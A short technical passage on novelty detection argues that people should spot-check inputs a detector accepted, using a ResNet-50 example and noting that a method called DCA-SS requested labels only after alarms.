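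People need to check some of the inputs that raised no alarm to find kinds of novelty they don't expect. Tematelewo suggests requesting a few labels to confirm or contradict the detector, which could have exposed both the missed activity combinations and the false alarm. In the ResNet-50 example, a random check of 30 accepted images would have about a 93% chance of including at least one novel image. DCA-SS never made such a check, because it requested labels only after an alarm, and then for the images that looked most novel.
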